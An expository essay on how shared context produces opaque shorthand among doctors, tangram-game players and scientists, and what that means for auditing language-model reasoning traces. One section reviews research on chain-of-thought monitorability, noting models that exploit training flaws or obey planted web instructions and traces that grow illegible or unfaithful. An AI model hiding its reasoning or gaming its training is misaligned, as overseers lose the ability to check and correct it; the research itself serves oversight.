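# How expert groups develop opaque shorthand and what that implies for auditing machine reasoning

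## What shorthand is, and what an auditor needs from it

Shorthand is writing or speech that is shorter than the full statement and relies on the audience to supply the rest. People who work together use it routinely, and so do people who write only for themselves. It saves time as long as the reader knows what the writer knew. It causes trouble when someone without that knowledge has to read it, such as a new nurse on the ward or an investigator after an accident. Engineers now face a related problem with language models. The most capable ones write long working notes before they answer, and people read those notes to check what the models are doing.

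A doctor in an emergency department might open a patient's record like this:

> 67M c/o SOB, h/o CHF, r/o PE

| As written | In full |
|---|---|
| 67M | 67-year-old man |
| c/o | complains of |
| SOB | shortness of breath |
| h/o | history of |
| CHF | congestive heart failure (the heart pumps too weakly and fluid builds up) |
| r/o | rule out |
| PE | pulmonary embolism (a blood clot lodged in an artery of the lung) |

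Written out, the note reads, "A 67-year-old man complains of shortness of breath, has a history of congestive heart failure, and needs tests to exclude a pulmonary embolism." Expansion means rewriting shorthand in full so that someone can check its meaning. Even this example took some judgement, because "PE" also stands for "physical examination", and a hurried reader can take "r/o" for "ruled out" and conclude that an embolism has been excluded when it is only suspected.

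### Three ways of shortening

Every short form in the doctor's line is an abbreviation, a shortened form that stands for a fixed longer one. An outsider, meaning a reader who has the text but lacks the writer's background knowledge, can look it up in a key, which is any document that states what the short forms stand for. Some hospitals keep a list of the abbreviations they accept. Looking up an abbreviation can still mislead, since researchers who study clinical notes have found that OD may mean "once daily", "right eye", "overdose" or "occupational disease". But the outsider can at least see that there is something to look up, and there are only a few possible meanings.

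A coined term is a word or phrase whose meaning only the group or the writer knows. The line has none, but suppose the doctor adds "?another bed nine", because a month earlier the team sent home a man from bed nine whose clot everyone had mistaken for heart failure. No dictionary gives that meaning, and because the words are ordinary English, an outsider may take "bed nine" for a location and not realize they have missed anything. To work out the meaning, an auditor has to collect the notes in which the phrase occurs and look at what those patients had in common and what the doctors did next. This takes a fair number of notes, and the team must have kept using the phrase to mean the same thing.

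Omission means leaving out a step or fact because the intended reader can supply it. Heart failure by itself often makes people breathless, so an outsider can't tell from the line why the doctor thought of a clot. The man may have had a swollen calf or just come off a long flight, or the doctor may order the test for every breathless patient over sixty. A colleague at the bedside would already know. Nothing in the line shows that a reason is missing, so a reader can notice the omission only by already knowing what should be there.

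### Neighbouring terms

Shared context, which linguists call common ground, is what the writer and the intended reader both know and can rely on. Legibility is how well a given reader can recover the meaning of a text, so any judgment of legibility has to specify the reader. A cardiologist reads the doctor's line at a glance, while the patient may understand only the age.

Jargon is the working vocabulary of a trade or field, and it is opaque to outsiders whether or not anyone intends that. Argot is the vocabulary of a group that has reasons to keep outsiders from understanding it. Scholars use these terms inconsistently, and any sharp boundary between them is partly a stipulation, but it is useful to distinguish them by the motive for concealment because that motive changes what an investigator should expect to find. Slang is informal vocabulary that speakers choose for its tone or to show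 that they belong. It need not shorten anything ("knackered" is longer than "tired"), and much of it is in general use.

The intended reader of a private note is its writer at a later date. Writer and reader share nearly all their context on the day of writing, but they share less as the writer forgets, and people sometimes can't understand their own old notes.

Ciphers, stenography and bad handwriting can all make a page hard to read, but they aren't shorthand in this sense. A cipher replaces letters or words according to a rule, and anyone who has the rule can recover the whole message. Stenography, which people also call shorthand, uses quick strokes for sounds and common words so that a clerk can keep up with speech, and another clerk who knows the system can read back nearly all of it. Bad handwriting obscures the marks themselves, so even a colleague who shares all the writer's context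 may be unable to read it. Typing the note out solves that problem but leaves "r/o PE" as opaque as before.

### What an auditor has to establish

An auditor, in the broad sense, is an outsider who must establish from records what people did, in what order, and why. This includes hospital reviewers and accident investigators as well as accountants. Auditors also need to know whether the record is complete.

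The doctor's line falls short of those needs. "r/o PE" expresses an intention, but doesn't show whether the man ever had a scan. The line has no time on it, so an auditor cannot tell whether the doctor thought of a clot at once or only after the usual treatment for heart failure had failed. It also omits the grounds, for the reason already given. Completeness is the hardest to settle, because nobody can confirm it from the text of the notes alone. The auditor has to check something else, such as the radiology department's log or whether the page numbers run without a break. Until that is settled, the lack of any scan in the notes is weak evidence that no scan took place.

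A perfect key would only turn the line into the full sentence given above, and the auditor would still have the same questions.

### Language models and their reasoning traces

A language model is a computer program that continues a text by predicting what comes next. It works in tokens, which are typically words or pieces of words. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives the example of "apple" as a single token and "un", "believ" and "able" as pieces. The program adds one token at a time, predicting each from all the text so far, including the tokens it has already added. Length for a model therefore means the number of tokens, and a rare abbreviation that looks short to a person may break into several.

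The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains the stages of training for lay readers. Developers first give the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts its weights, the strengths of the connections inside it, when it makes mistakes. One method they use afterwards is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs the developers want and penalises it for those they do not. In mathematics and programming, much of the marking can be automatic. The model attempts a problem, often several times, and a program compares each final answer with the correct one. The training procedure then adjusts the weights so that whatever the model wrote on the way to the correct answers becomes more likely next time.

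A model's reasoning trace, also called its chain of thought, is the text it writes before its answer. Under this kind of training, nobody grades the trace for clarity. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the reward is given for the answer, so training shapes the trace only through its contribution to a rewarded answer. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that the model learns to write traces that help it produce a good output, but people then use those traces to predict whether the output will have some property they care about. The traces can lose distinctions that matter only for that prediction. Developers sometimes also add a length penalty, a deduction from the reward for each token, which directly rewards shorter traces.

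People still read traces because they can be very revealing. Korbak and colleagues note that models which exploit flaws in their training, or obey instructions planted on a website, often say so in plain words (for example, "Let's hack"). They also give a structural reason to expect traces to be informative. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information moves upward through a stack of layers as the model computes each token, and it can return to the bottom only through the token the model has just written. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text at some point, though a person may not be able to understand what is written there. Korbak and colleagues allow that a model could use tokens with completely different meanings, which would amount to a language of coined terms, but they think the habits of ordinary language that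 models acquire in early training make this less likely. The structural argument doesn't cover easier tasks, which the model could do without a trace, so there an auditor can rely only on the model's tendency to write out its reasoning anyway.

People who oversee models do much the same work as other auditors. In *Loss of Oversight*, a report that Britain's AI Security Institute published in May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues divide this work into auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use, and investigating incidents afterwards. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one AI agent to review another's actions and reasoning text. Human and AI reviewers both depend on what is usually called monitorability. The institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines this as the degree to which people can tell from a system's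 actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Monitorability includes the legibility of a trace but is broader.

In an experiment at Google DeepMind, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) measured separately whether a reader can understand a trace and whether the trace includes the steps the reader needs. As they describe in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, they had a language model grade traces from 0 to 4 on two scales. The legibility scale measures whether a person with the same language abilities as the questioner could understand the trace. The coverage scale measures whether the trace contains all the steps that person would need to reach the same answer. To test the grader, the researchers deliberately damaged traces that had led to correct answers on hard questions. Distortions such as encoding the text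 or putting it into a made-up language lowered the legibility score to between 0 and 2. Deleting paragraphs or an important step lowered coverage, while the legibility of the remaining text often stayed high.

This is a controlled version of the doctor's missing reason, since the rest of the trace still reads well after a step is removed. The grader could catch the loss because it had to check whether the trace supported the answer, not just whether the trace made sense. Undamaged traces from five models of that year scored above 95 per cent on both scales, so reasoning models did not start out hard to read.

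A trace may be clear, with no step missing, and still not give the considerations that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) therefore distinguishes faithfulness, which is whether the stated reasoning reflects what drove the model's behaviour, from monitorability, which there means whether an outside monitor can detect errors or misconduct. Stated reasoning can be unfaithful without any intent to hide. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems often came with invalid reasoning, more often on the harder problems, even though there was no monitor to evade. Doctors also write up their reasons after the event, so an auditor of either kind of record has to keep in mind that the stated reasons may not be the ones that led to the decision.

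Developers now report that traces are becoming less useful for oversight, and *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) collects their disclosures. OpenAI acknowledged "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in GPT-6 Astra (September 2026). It also printed plain-language versions beside the original traces in a report on misbehaving agents, and Davies and Bearman presume it did so because readers would have found the originals illegible. Google DeepMind judged its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models, though its traces were still legible. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI expect the difficulty to grow as models become more intelligent.

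Pachocki and colleagues base their forecast on how much a model can do without a trace and how far it can control what its trace contains. Neither ability requires shorthand, so a model could become harder to monitor in both respects while still writing good English. The translated traces are closer to the doctor's line, because the text exists but an outsider cannot follow it.

Human shorthand grows opaque when people are under pressure to be brief and their readers can fill in what they leave out. The question is whether machine reasoning will also grow opaque, now that training rewards the answer and sometimes penalizes length, and whether the remedies for human shorthand (keys, expansion, and rules about what a record must contain) would work on a trace. One reason for doubt is that a doctor abbreviates for a colleague and has a fair idea of what that colleague knows, whereas during ordinary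 training the only reader that has to follow a trace is the model writing it.

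## Why people who share context say less

In 1949 the American linguist George Kingsley Zipf traced the length of words to a conflict between speaker and listener. The speaker would save the most effort with a very small vocabulary, at the extreme one word for everything, while the listener would do best with a different word for every meaning, which would leave nothing to work out. Zipf called these the speaker's economy and the auditor's economy, using "auditor" in its old sense of a listener. *Zipf's law revisited* summarizes the argument as a pull by speakers toward unification (few words, each in constant use) and by hearers toward diversification (many words, each with a narrow meaning). Powers (1998), in *Applications and Explanations of Zipf's Law*, describes the outcome as a balance between the two people's efforts.

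One way to satisfy both is to keep the short forms for whatever comes up most. Zipf pointed out in 1935 that frequent words tend to be short, a pattern linguists now call the law of abbreviation. *Frequency, Informativity and Word Length* gives the examples of "it", "go" and "nice", which are shorter than "entity", "locomote" and "agreeable", and reports that the pattern held in all 986 languages researchers had tested. Petrini, Casas-i-Muñoz and colleagues (2023), in *Direct and indirect evidence of compression of word lengths*, also found it in speech in 46 languages, measuring a word's length by how long it takes to say.

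The law holds only loosely. *How (Non-)Optimal is the Lexicon?* (2021) calls the correlation modest and points to rules about which sounds can follow each other, which prevent languages from using every possible short form. Some words also stay long to help listeners. *Word Forms Reflect Trade-Offs Between Speaker Effort and Robust Listener Recognition* argues that rare words need forms distinctive enough for people to recognize.

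### Short names under pressure

The correlation doesn't prove that people shorten words to save effort. Random typing, including the space bar, would also produce short "words" more often than long ones. Kanwal, Smith and colleagues therefore ran an experiment that switched each of Zipf's two pressures on and off (*Zipf's Law of Abbreviation and the Principle of Least Effort*, 2017).

In one experiment, 124 people learned names for two plant-like alien objects, seeing one object 24 times and the other 8 times. Each object had its own long name, "zopekil" or "zopudon", and both shared the short name "zop". Anyone who saved effort by using "zop" for both objects would therefore be ambiguous.

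In the main condition, people then played in pairs. One player saw an object, chose its long or short name, and held down the mouse button while the letters appeared one at a time, 1.2 seconds apart. The partner guessed which object it named, and both learned whether the guess was right. The researchers promised a bonus to the pair that finished fastest with the most correct guesses. In the other conditions, they removed the delay, the partner, or both.

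| | Slow letters, and time counts | Names go through at once |
|---|---|---|
| A partner has to guess the object | Most used "zop" for the frequent object and the long name for the rare one | Most used long names for both |
| No partner | Most used "zop" for both | Most avoided "zop", though some used it for the frequent object |

Zipf's pattern appeared reliably only when players were in a hurry and also had a partner who needed to understand them. Over one player's 32 turns, sending long names every time takes about 269 seconds. Using "zop" for only the frequent object cuts that to about 154 seconds with no loss of clarity. Using "zop" for every object takes 115 seconds, but the partner can then only guess which one is meant.

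In this game, the frequent object's label got shorter on average over the rounds, but the rare object's label stayed about as long as at the start because "zop" was already taken. Repetition alone therefore did not shorten names. One player recalled waiting until the partner had sent "zop" twice for the same object, "and then we had a mutual understanding that that's what the Zop was".

About a third of the players in the main condition ended up with a less efficient system, and a few used "zop" consistently for the rare object. Kanwal and colleagues think these players kept a convention that began by accident. If the short name happened to work for the rare object early on, the partner might copy it, and changing it later would have led to wrong guesses. An outsider who saw "zop" in the records, and knew how often each object came up, would reasonably guess that it meant the frequent one,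 but would be wrong every time for these pairs.

*Human-machine interactions with clinical phrase prediction system* reports a similar pattern in a much larger language than one with two objects and three words. This observational study involved 10,774 different labels and 1,763 French-speaking health workers, who typed short queries into a system that completed medical phrases. With practice they made their queries more accurate, typically by adding only a character or two when a shorter query had failed to get them the right phrase.

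### Frequency or predictability

Zipf tied a word's length to how often people use it. In 2011 Piantadosi and colleagues proposed that predictability in context matters more. The measure is surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability in its context. A word that a reader had an even chance of guessing has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with one chance in a thousand has about 10 bits. If speakers try to convey as much at each moment as the listener can take in, a word's length should follow its average surprisal across all the places where it occurs.

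Pimentel and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Optimality of Word Lengths* (2023), set the two hypotheses against each other. They first derived Zipf's law from the assumption that a language keeps its average word as short as possible. The ideal length of a word w is then roughly

length(w) ≈ −log p(w),

where p(w) is the word's overall frequency and the base of the logarithm is the number of letters or sounds available. With 26 letters and no restrictions on combining them, a word that made up one in 676 of all words would have two letters, and one that made up one in 17,576 would have three. Real words run longer because no language allows every combination.

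Frequency predicted word lengths better than surprisal did. *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (2024) confirmed this with corrected calculations, and found that surprisal predicted length less well as the language models used to estimate it improved. This counts against the 2011 proposal, since a real effect should become clearer with better measurement.

Frequency is therefore the better-supported explanation of word length across a whole language. But a dictionary word has a fixed length, while its predictability changes from sentence to sentence. Speakers who have a choice of forms can use a shorter one when the meaning is predictable. They use a pronoun when it's obvious whom they mean, and they drop the "that" from "I think that it's raining". In *Language-users choose short words in predictive contexts in an artificial language task*, Kanwal, Smith and colleagues observed the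 same preference in people who had only just learned the words. A team's shorthand consists largely of choices like these, so it depends on how predictable the meaning is to the team, even if that meaning is rare in the language at large.

### The outsider's deficit in bits

Information theory puts a number on how much the shared context saves. Let M be the meaning that a writer wants to convey and C the context that writer and reader share. A reader without the context starts with an uncertainty of

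H(M) = −Σ p(m) log₂ p(m),

summed over the possible meanings m. This quantity, called entropy, is 1 bit for two equally likely meanings and 2 bits for four. A reader who has the context starts with the smaller uncertainty H(M|C), which applies the same formula to the probabilities within each context and then averages over contexts. An insider therefore needs only H(M|C) bits from the message. The outsider needs all of H(M), and so lacks the difference,

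I(M;C) = H(M) − H(M|C),

which is known as the mutual information between meaning and context. It is also exactly what the writer saves by writing for an insider.

The medical abbreviation OD has four meanings. Suppose that four teams in a hospital write it equally often, and that each team intends a different one of those meanings 90 per cent of the time. For each team, the other three meanings share the remaining 10 per cent.

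| Who wrote "OD" | Once daily | Right eye | Overdose | Occupational disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone in the hospital | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Someone in the eye clinic | 3.3% | 90% | 3.3% | 3.3% |

For a reader who doesn't know which team wrote the note, H(M) is 2 bits. For a colleague in the eye clinic the sum has one large term and three small ones:

0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 3 × 0.033 × log₂(30) ≈ 0.14 + 0.49 = 0.63 bits.

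The other teams' figures are the same with the columns swapped, so H(M|C) is about 0.63 and the outsider lacks about 1.37 bits that the colleague has. The colleague will guess correctly nine times in ten, and the outsider one time in four.

A reader who is wrong about which team wrote the notes does worse than one who admits to having no idea. A pharmacist who reads the eye clinic's notes as if they came from a ward where OD usually means "once daily" will expect to be right 90 per cent of the time but will be right about 3 per cent of the time. The average surprisal of the true meaning is about 4.75 bits for that pharmacist, compared with 2 bits for a reader who treats all four meanings as equally likely.

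A few words can close a gap of this kind. The heading "eye clinic" would explain every "OD" on the page. If the only thing an outsider doesn't know is which of four teams wrote a page, they are missing at most 2 bits of information, even if the page contains twenty ambiguous abbreviations, because 2 bits are enough to identify the team. Context that consists of many separate events is much harder to supply. Knowing the team's name doesn't help a reader understand "?another bed nine", the term coined in the emergency department, because only that one patient's story explains it, and the next coined term will require a different story.

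Omission is the extreme case of the same shortening. When the context leaves no doubt about a step, H(M|C) is zero, and the writer can leave the step out without a colleague losing any information. An outsider, who lacks the context, is then missing all of H(M).

The arithmetic understates the outsider's difficulty because it assumes a reader who knows all four possible meanings and how common each one is. With a coined term, the right meaning may not be among those an outsider considers.

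### How pairs shorten their descriptions

Psychologists have studied how shared context builds up from almost nothing by having pairs of people talk about pictures that have no names. In an experiment Krauss and Weinheimer published in 1964, one pair first called a shape an "upside-down martini glass in a wire stand". With repetition, the pair shortened this to "inverted martini glass", then "martini glass", and finally "martini".

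*Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) reports the best-known version. Two Stanford students sat on either side of an opaque screen, each with the same 12 cards. The cards showed tangrams, which are silhouettes built from seven simple pieces that look vaguely like people or animals. One student, the director, had the cards in a fixed order and had to get the other, the matcher, to arrange theirs the same way. They could talk as much as they liked. Eight pairs each did this six times, with the same figures in a new order each time, and misplaced only 2 per cent of them.

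One director first described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front", and by the fourth round called it "the ice skater". Directors averaged 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth, with the steepest drop between the first and second rounds. The average number of turns they took to get a figure placed fell from 3.7 to about one.

The researchers found that having fewer cards left to choose from explained only part of why descriptions got shorter during a round. With fewer cards left, the director needs less information to single one out, and the last card hardly needs a description. In the first round, directors used about 4.6 fewer words with each position they filled. The number of cards left falls in the same way every round, so if that were the only cause, the decline should have been equally steep each time. Instead it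 was only 1 word per position in the second round and 0.4 in the sixth. Once a pair had agreed on "the ice skater", the number of other cards left made little difference.

Some of the words that speakers drop carried no information. Between the first round and the last, directors' self-corrections fell from 85 to 6, and the number of words they repeated fell from 47 to 1. Galati and Brennan (2010) note that hedges such as "sort of" also disappear once a listener has accepted a description. A record can therefore become much shorter before an outsider loses anything useful.

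Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs attribute the shortening to the exchange between the two people. The director offers a description, and the matcher accepts it, asks for more, or suggests something better. They move on when both believe that the matcher has understood well enough for the task. When one director called a figure "the rabbit" and the matcher only said "uh", the director added that the rabbit was asleep, with its ears and head pointing down, and the matcher said okay. The share of placements that needed only a single description and an "okay" rose from 18 per cent in the first round to 55 per cent in the second and 84 per cent in the last. Once the matcher has accepted a description, the director's next one can be a reminder of it.

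Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs contrasted this with what they called the literary model, in which speakers refer to things as if writing to distant readers who cannot answer. Clark and Bangerter (2004), in *Changing Ideas about Reference*, give the philosopher John Searle's account as an example of the older view, that a speaker only has to produce an expression that picks out the right thing. The literary model describes conversation badly but fits an auditor's position rather well, because the auditor is a distant reader of words that the speakers never adjusted for anyone outside their group.

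### Why the listener's replies matter

Repetition alone doesn't make people shorten their descriptions. Atkinson, Mills and Smith (2019) review the evidence in *Social Group Effects on the Emergence of Communicative Conventions and Language Complexity*. In 1992 Hupet and Chantraine had people describe the same tangrams repeatedly for absent recipients. Some expected one person to receive all the descriptions, and others expected a new person each time. Neither group's descriptions got shorter. Krauss and Weinheimer found in 1966 that descriptions shortened faster when listeners could respond during them than when they could respond only afterward.

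A director who hears nothing back can't tell which details the matcher needed, so the safe choice is to keep them all. A quick "okay" after "the ice skater" shows that the matcher didn't need to hear about the arms, and a puzzled "uh" shows that something is still missing. Early replies have the most influence because later descriptions start from whatever the pair accepted first.

Players in Kanwal's experiment shortened names even when they had no partner to confirm understanding. They were timed and earned a bonus for speed. A short name was ready to click, and they used it for both objects. So people will shorten without a reader's agreement if something else penalizes length.

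Researchers can use larger collections of games to check how much the replies help at the moment they occur. Hawkins, Frank and Goodman, in *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games* (2019), released an open collection of tangram games that pairs had played online. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) reports that the part in which directors described one specified figure at a time contains 7,867 messages from 83 games. In the first round, matchers who replied to the director chose the wrong figure 20 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for matchers who stayed silent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The comparison is hard to interpret because matchers may have replied mainly when a description was confusing. Still, it suggests that replies help more with the names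 a pair will use later than with immediate accuracy.

Replies also make a pair's names more particular to that pair. Different pairs arrive at different names for the same figure, and researchers call such an agreed way of seeing a thing a conceptual pact. (Artificial agents can apparently play these games well without forming pacts, as *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) reports.)

### Whether speakers allow for a newcomer

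If shorthand depends on what the listener knows, a considerate speaker should say more to someone new, and speakers often do. In 1987 Isaacs and Clark asked pairs of people to arrange pictures of New York City landmarks by talking about them. Some participants knew the city and others didn't. The partners worked out each other's level of knowledge almost immediately. People who knew New York could use the landmarks' names with each other, but they described the landmarks to novices, often adding the names. The novices learned the names, and the exchanges became more efficient.

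In tangram tasks, the person describing the figures also goes back to fuller descriptions when they get a new partner, as Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) and others found. Rogers, Fay and Maybery (2013) report in *Audience Design through Social Interaction during Group Discussion* that people write longer messages for someone else than for themselves, even without a live partner.

Speakers may not adjust their pronunciation to what their listeners know. In *Controlling the Intelligibility of Referring Expressions in Dialogue*, Bard, Anderson and colleagues cut individual words out of recordings of people discussing landmarks on a map and played them to strangers. A landmark's name was less clear the second time a speaker introduced it, even when the speaker was now talking to someone who had not heard the first mention. Names also became less clear when repeated after the listener had said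 the landmark was not on their map. Clarity depended on what the speaker had already said or heard, regardless of what the listener knew. Galati and Brennan disagree with that conclusion because they found that speakers' expressions were more intelligible when addressed to a new listener than to an old one.

Both sets of results may be right, because people choose between "the ice skater" and a full description more deliberately than they articulate a word. But Bard's result should worry anyone who relies on handover notes. A nurse has usually told the same story several times before writing one, and it would be natural to abbreviate it even for a colleague who hasn't heard it. This is an extrapolation from speech, since nobody in these experiments was writing such a note.

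### Overhearers

In 1989 Schober and Clark added a third person to the tangram game. These overhearers listened to the director and matcher and tried to arrange the figures themselves, but could not speak. They placed fewer figures correctly than the matchers did, even when they had listened from the beginning, and those who started listening in the third round did worse still.

*It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (2024) sets out the classification of overhearers that Clark later used. Bystanders are overhearers whose presence the speakers know about, while eavesdroppers listen in secret or at a later time. An auditor with a transcript counts as an eavesdropper.

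The difference between a matcher and an overhearer is that the pair keeps explaining until the matcher understands, whether or not the overhearer does. A matcher who sees the figure as a dancer can steer the director toward "dancer", while an overhearer who sees a bird has to work with whatever description the pair settles on. If the overhearer is still unsure when the matcher says "okay", the conversation moves on, and the next round's shorter description is hard to follow without having understood the last one. So an overhearer who gets lost in the first round tends to stay lost. Hearing "okay" on the recording also doesn't tell the overhearer which card the matcher picked up.

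In the notation used earlier, a transcript T is part of the shared context C but not all of it. Someone who has read every word still lacks

H(M|T) − H(M|C) = I(M;C|T),

which is what the rest of the context contributes once the transcript is known. In the tangram game the rest includes the card in the matcher's hand and whatever the matcher took a phrase to mean. In a hospital it includes the patient.

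In a 1999 study by Fox Tree, cited by Atkinson and colleagues, outsiders still understood descriptions from a dialogue better than descriptions that one person had recorded alone. One explanation is that two people who try different ways of seeing a figure are more likely to find one that a third person shares. An auditor choosing between records of equal length might do better with an email thread in which someone asked questions than with one person's memo.

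### Strangers who read late descriptions

Newer experiments have found that these private names are less opaque than one might expect. Atkinson and colleagues had groups of two or three play a typed version of the tangram game. They then took 270 descriptions, each from the fourth time a group had described a figure, and asked 345 strangers online to pick the right figure from 24. The strangers were right 51 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for guessing. Success varied widely between descriptions, from zero to 93 per cent.

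The researchers had first edited the descriptions to avoid confusing the strangers, removing phrases such as "same", "from first round" and "we described that one as". These phrases depend most on shared history, so the figure for the unedited descriptions would probably be lower.

*Idiosyncratic but not opaque* (Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues, 2025) used descriptions from a large collection of games that Boyce and others had published in 2024. In each game, a group of two to six people described the same 12 tangrams to each other by chat over six rounds. In one test, 60 strangers read messages from the first and last rounds of 40 games, in random order and without the surrounding conversation. They picked the right tangram 62 per cent of the time, compared with 8.3 per cent for guessing. They did slightly worse on last-round messages, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

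A second test, with 60 more readers and 163 games, did find a loss. The odds of a correct choice were about a third lower for last-round descriptions, enough to lower a reader's accuracy from 62 per cent to roughly 51. The test compared two extremes. In some games, one player was the describer throughout and the matchers could write back freely. In others, the describer changed every round and the matchers could send only four emoji. Descriptions lost less clarity over the rounds in the emoji games, which fits the account of feedback above, because people who can negotiate freely can settle on stranger names.

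In Boyce and colleagues' first test, the number of words in a description made no detectable difference to how hard it was to understand, and in the second, longer descriptions helped only slightly. Descriptions were much easier to understand when they resembled what other people said about the same figure. The researchers had not planned that analysis in advance, but the effect was strong in both tests. "Ice skater" is short and easy to understand if most people can see a skater in the shape, but a stranger would have to guess at an equally short name based on a private joke. An auditor who flags records only because they are short will therefore flag many that are clear.

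Group size has a less consistent effect on how transparent the names stay, even though a larger group has more people who must understand them. Atkinson and colleagues found no reliable difference between pairs and trios, though these sizes may be too close to show an effect. In Boyce's first test, strangers found the late descriptions from six-person games easier to understand than those from pairs, but the early ones harder. Fay and colleagues, who had people communicate by drawing, found in 2008 that outsiders could interpret signs from communities of eight more easily than signs from isolated pairs.

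These strangers could all see the possible answers, an advantage auditors rarely have. Picking one of 12 pictures takes at most 3.6 bits of information, and a vague hint can rule out most of the pictures. Someone who reads "bed nine" in a patient's notes has no list of possible meanings to check it against.

Boyce and colleagues then tested what a transcript adds. They picked ten games with especially idiosyncratic names and had 196 people each read all of one game. Half saw the descriptions in their original order and half saw them shuffled. After each choice, the readers learned whether they were right. *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision-language models* (2025), which describes the same data, adds that readers who chose wrongly did not learn which figure was correct.

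Reading the transcript in order, rather than shuffled, multiplied the odds of a correct choice by 2.24. Having played in the game multiplied them by a further 4.35. Someone who would get half the descriptions right from a shuffled transcript would therefore get about 69 per cent right with the transcript in order, and about 91 per cent as a player. The benefit of reading in order seemed to fade in the later rounds, but the players' advantage did not.

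Boyce and colleagues warn that players and readers may have differed in how hard they tried. Some of the gap could therefore come from readers missing clues in the transcript that a more patient reader would find. A professional investigator with weeks to spend might close part of the gap, but could not recover a meaning that the players had settled on without typing it.

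## Professional jargon: economy, membership and status

Professional writing is dense with terms that outsiders can't follow, and some of it is hard even for members of the profession. This is somewhat surprising, because people who get no replies tend to keep their descriptions long, and professionals mostly write for colleagues they will never meet, who can't reply as they read. By contrast, two people sorting tangrams can settle on a short name like "the ice skater" within minutes because the matcher replies.

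The obvious explanation for jargon is economy. A technical term expresses in a word or two a concept that would take a sentence or a page to explain. Statisticians write "confidence interval" for a range they calculate from a sample using a method that captures the true value in, say, 95 per cent of samples. Readers who have learned the term understand it at a glance, and repeating the definition every time would be tedious. But people may also use jargon because their colleagues do and doing so is part of belonging to the group, or because it makes them look like experts. These explanations lead to different predictions.

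| Account | Which terms should spread | Who should use them most |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Short names for things that come up often | Anyone whose readers already know the terms |
| Membership | Whatever the group currently uses, short or not | People who are settling into the group |
| Status | Terms that sound expert | People who worry about how others rank them |

A single term can save words and signal both membership and status. A doctoral student who writes "confidence interval" saves a line of explanation, sounds like the rest of the department and perhaps impresses an examiner. To find out how much economy contributes to the use of jargon, researchers need cases where a term saves little or nothing, or where people who would save the same amount use jargon differently.

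### Acronyms that rarely come back

Acronyms should be the clearest example of jargon that saves space, since they are nearly always shorter than what they stand for. Barnett and Doubleday (2020), in *The growth of acronyms in the scientific literature*, searched more than 24 million titles and 18 million abstracts from health and medical journals from 1950 to 2019. They counted any word in which at least half the characters were capitals, which includes "mRNA" but not "N95". In abstracts, acronyms rose from 0.4 per 100 words in 1956 to 4.1 in 2019. Of the 1.1 million different acronyms they found, 30 per cent appeared once and another 49 per cent appeared between two and ten times. Only 0.2 per cent, just over 2,000, appeared more than 10,000 times.

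Those percentages are weaker evidence against economy than they seem. Any large body of text contains many words that occur only once, and a count of different acronyms gives a one-off the same weight as DNA, which appeared 2.4 million times. The published counts add up to about 16 million uses for the twenty most common acronyms, and at most about 6 million for the 880,000 or so that appeared ten times or fewer. A reader of abstracts is therefore much more likely to encounter one of those twenty than one of the rare ones.

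Reuse is stronger evidence, because if scientists coined acronyms for things their field needs to mention often, others in the field should pick them up. Barnett and Doubleday found that only 11 per cent of new acronyms appeared in a different paper in the same journal within a year. The time to reuse has also been growing since about 1965.

An acronym that appears in only one paper can take far more of its readers' time than it saves its writer. A writer who abbreviates a three-word term has to give the full term once, with the acronym beside it, and can then use the acronym alone. Over n mentions that makes 3 + n words rather than 3n. The writer saves one word with two mentions and seven words with five, and typing seven words takes perhaps ten seconds. If 500 people read the paper and each spends five seconds looking back for the definition, together they lose about 40 minutes. Later papers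 that used the same acronym could make up for that time, but for most new acronyms no such paper appears, at least not in the same journal within the year.

Writers gain even less from abbreviating shorter terms. "Heart rate" is only two words, so "HR" saves no words before the third mention, and, as Barnett and Doubleday point out, it never saves a syllable. It can also mean "hazard ratio" or "hour". They view MMT more favourably, which replaces the sixteen syllables of "methylcyclopentadienyl manganese tricarbonyl", though some readers will take it for methadone maintenance treatment.

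The study covered only titles and abstracts, so it may understate the benefit of acronyms. An acronym that occurs once in an abstract may occur fifty times in the full paper, where it would save 97 words and readers would soon learn it. Acronyms also help writers meet word limits, because each counts as one word however long the phrase it replaces. But the average abstract grew from 128 words in 1962 to 220 in 2019, so scientists used any words they saved with acronyms to say more.

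### "Furthermore" and "novel"

Acronyms are only part of what makes a scientific abstract hard to read. Plavén-Sigray, Matheson and colleagues (2017), in *The readability of scientific texts is decreasing over time*, scored 709,577 abstracts from 123 journals with two standard formulas. One of them, Flesch Reading Ease, is

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word).

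A text with a readability score of 100 suits a child of ten or eleven, and college graduates should be able to read anything that scores above zero. In 1960, 14 per cent of the abstracts scored below zero, and by 2015 the share had risen to 22 per cent. Readability fell in all twelve fields studied, and only two journals clearly improved.

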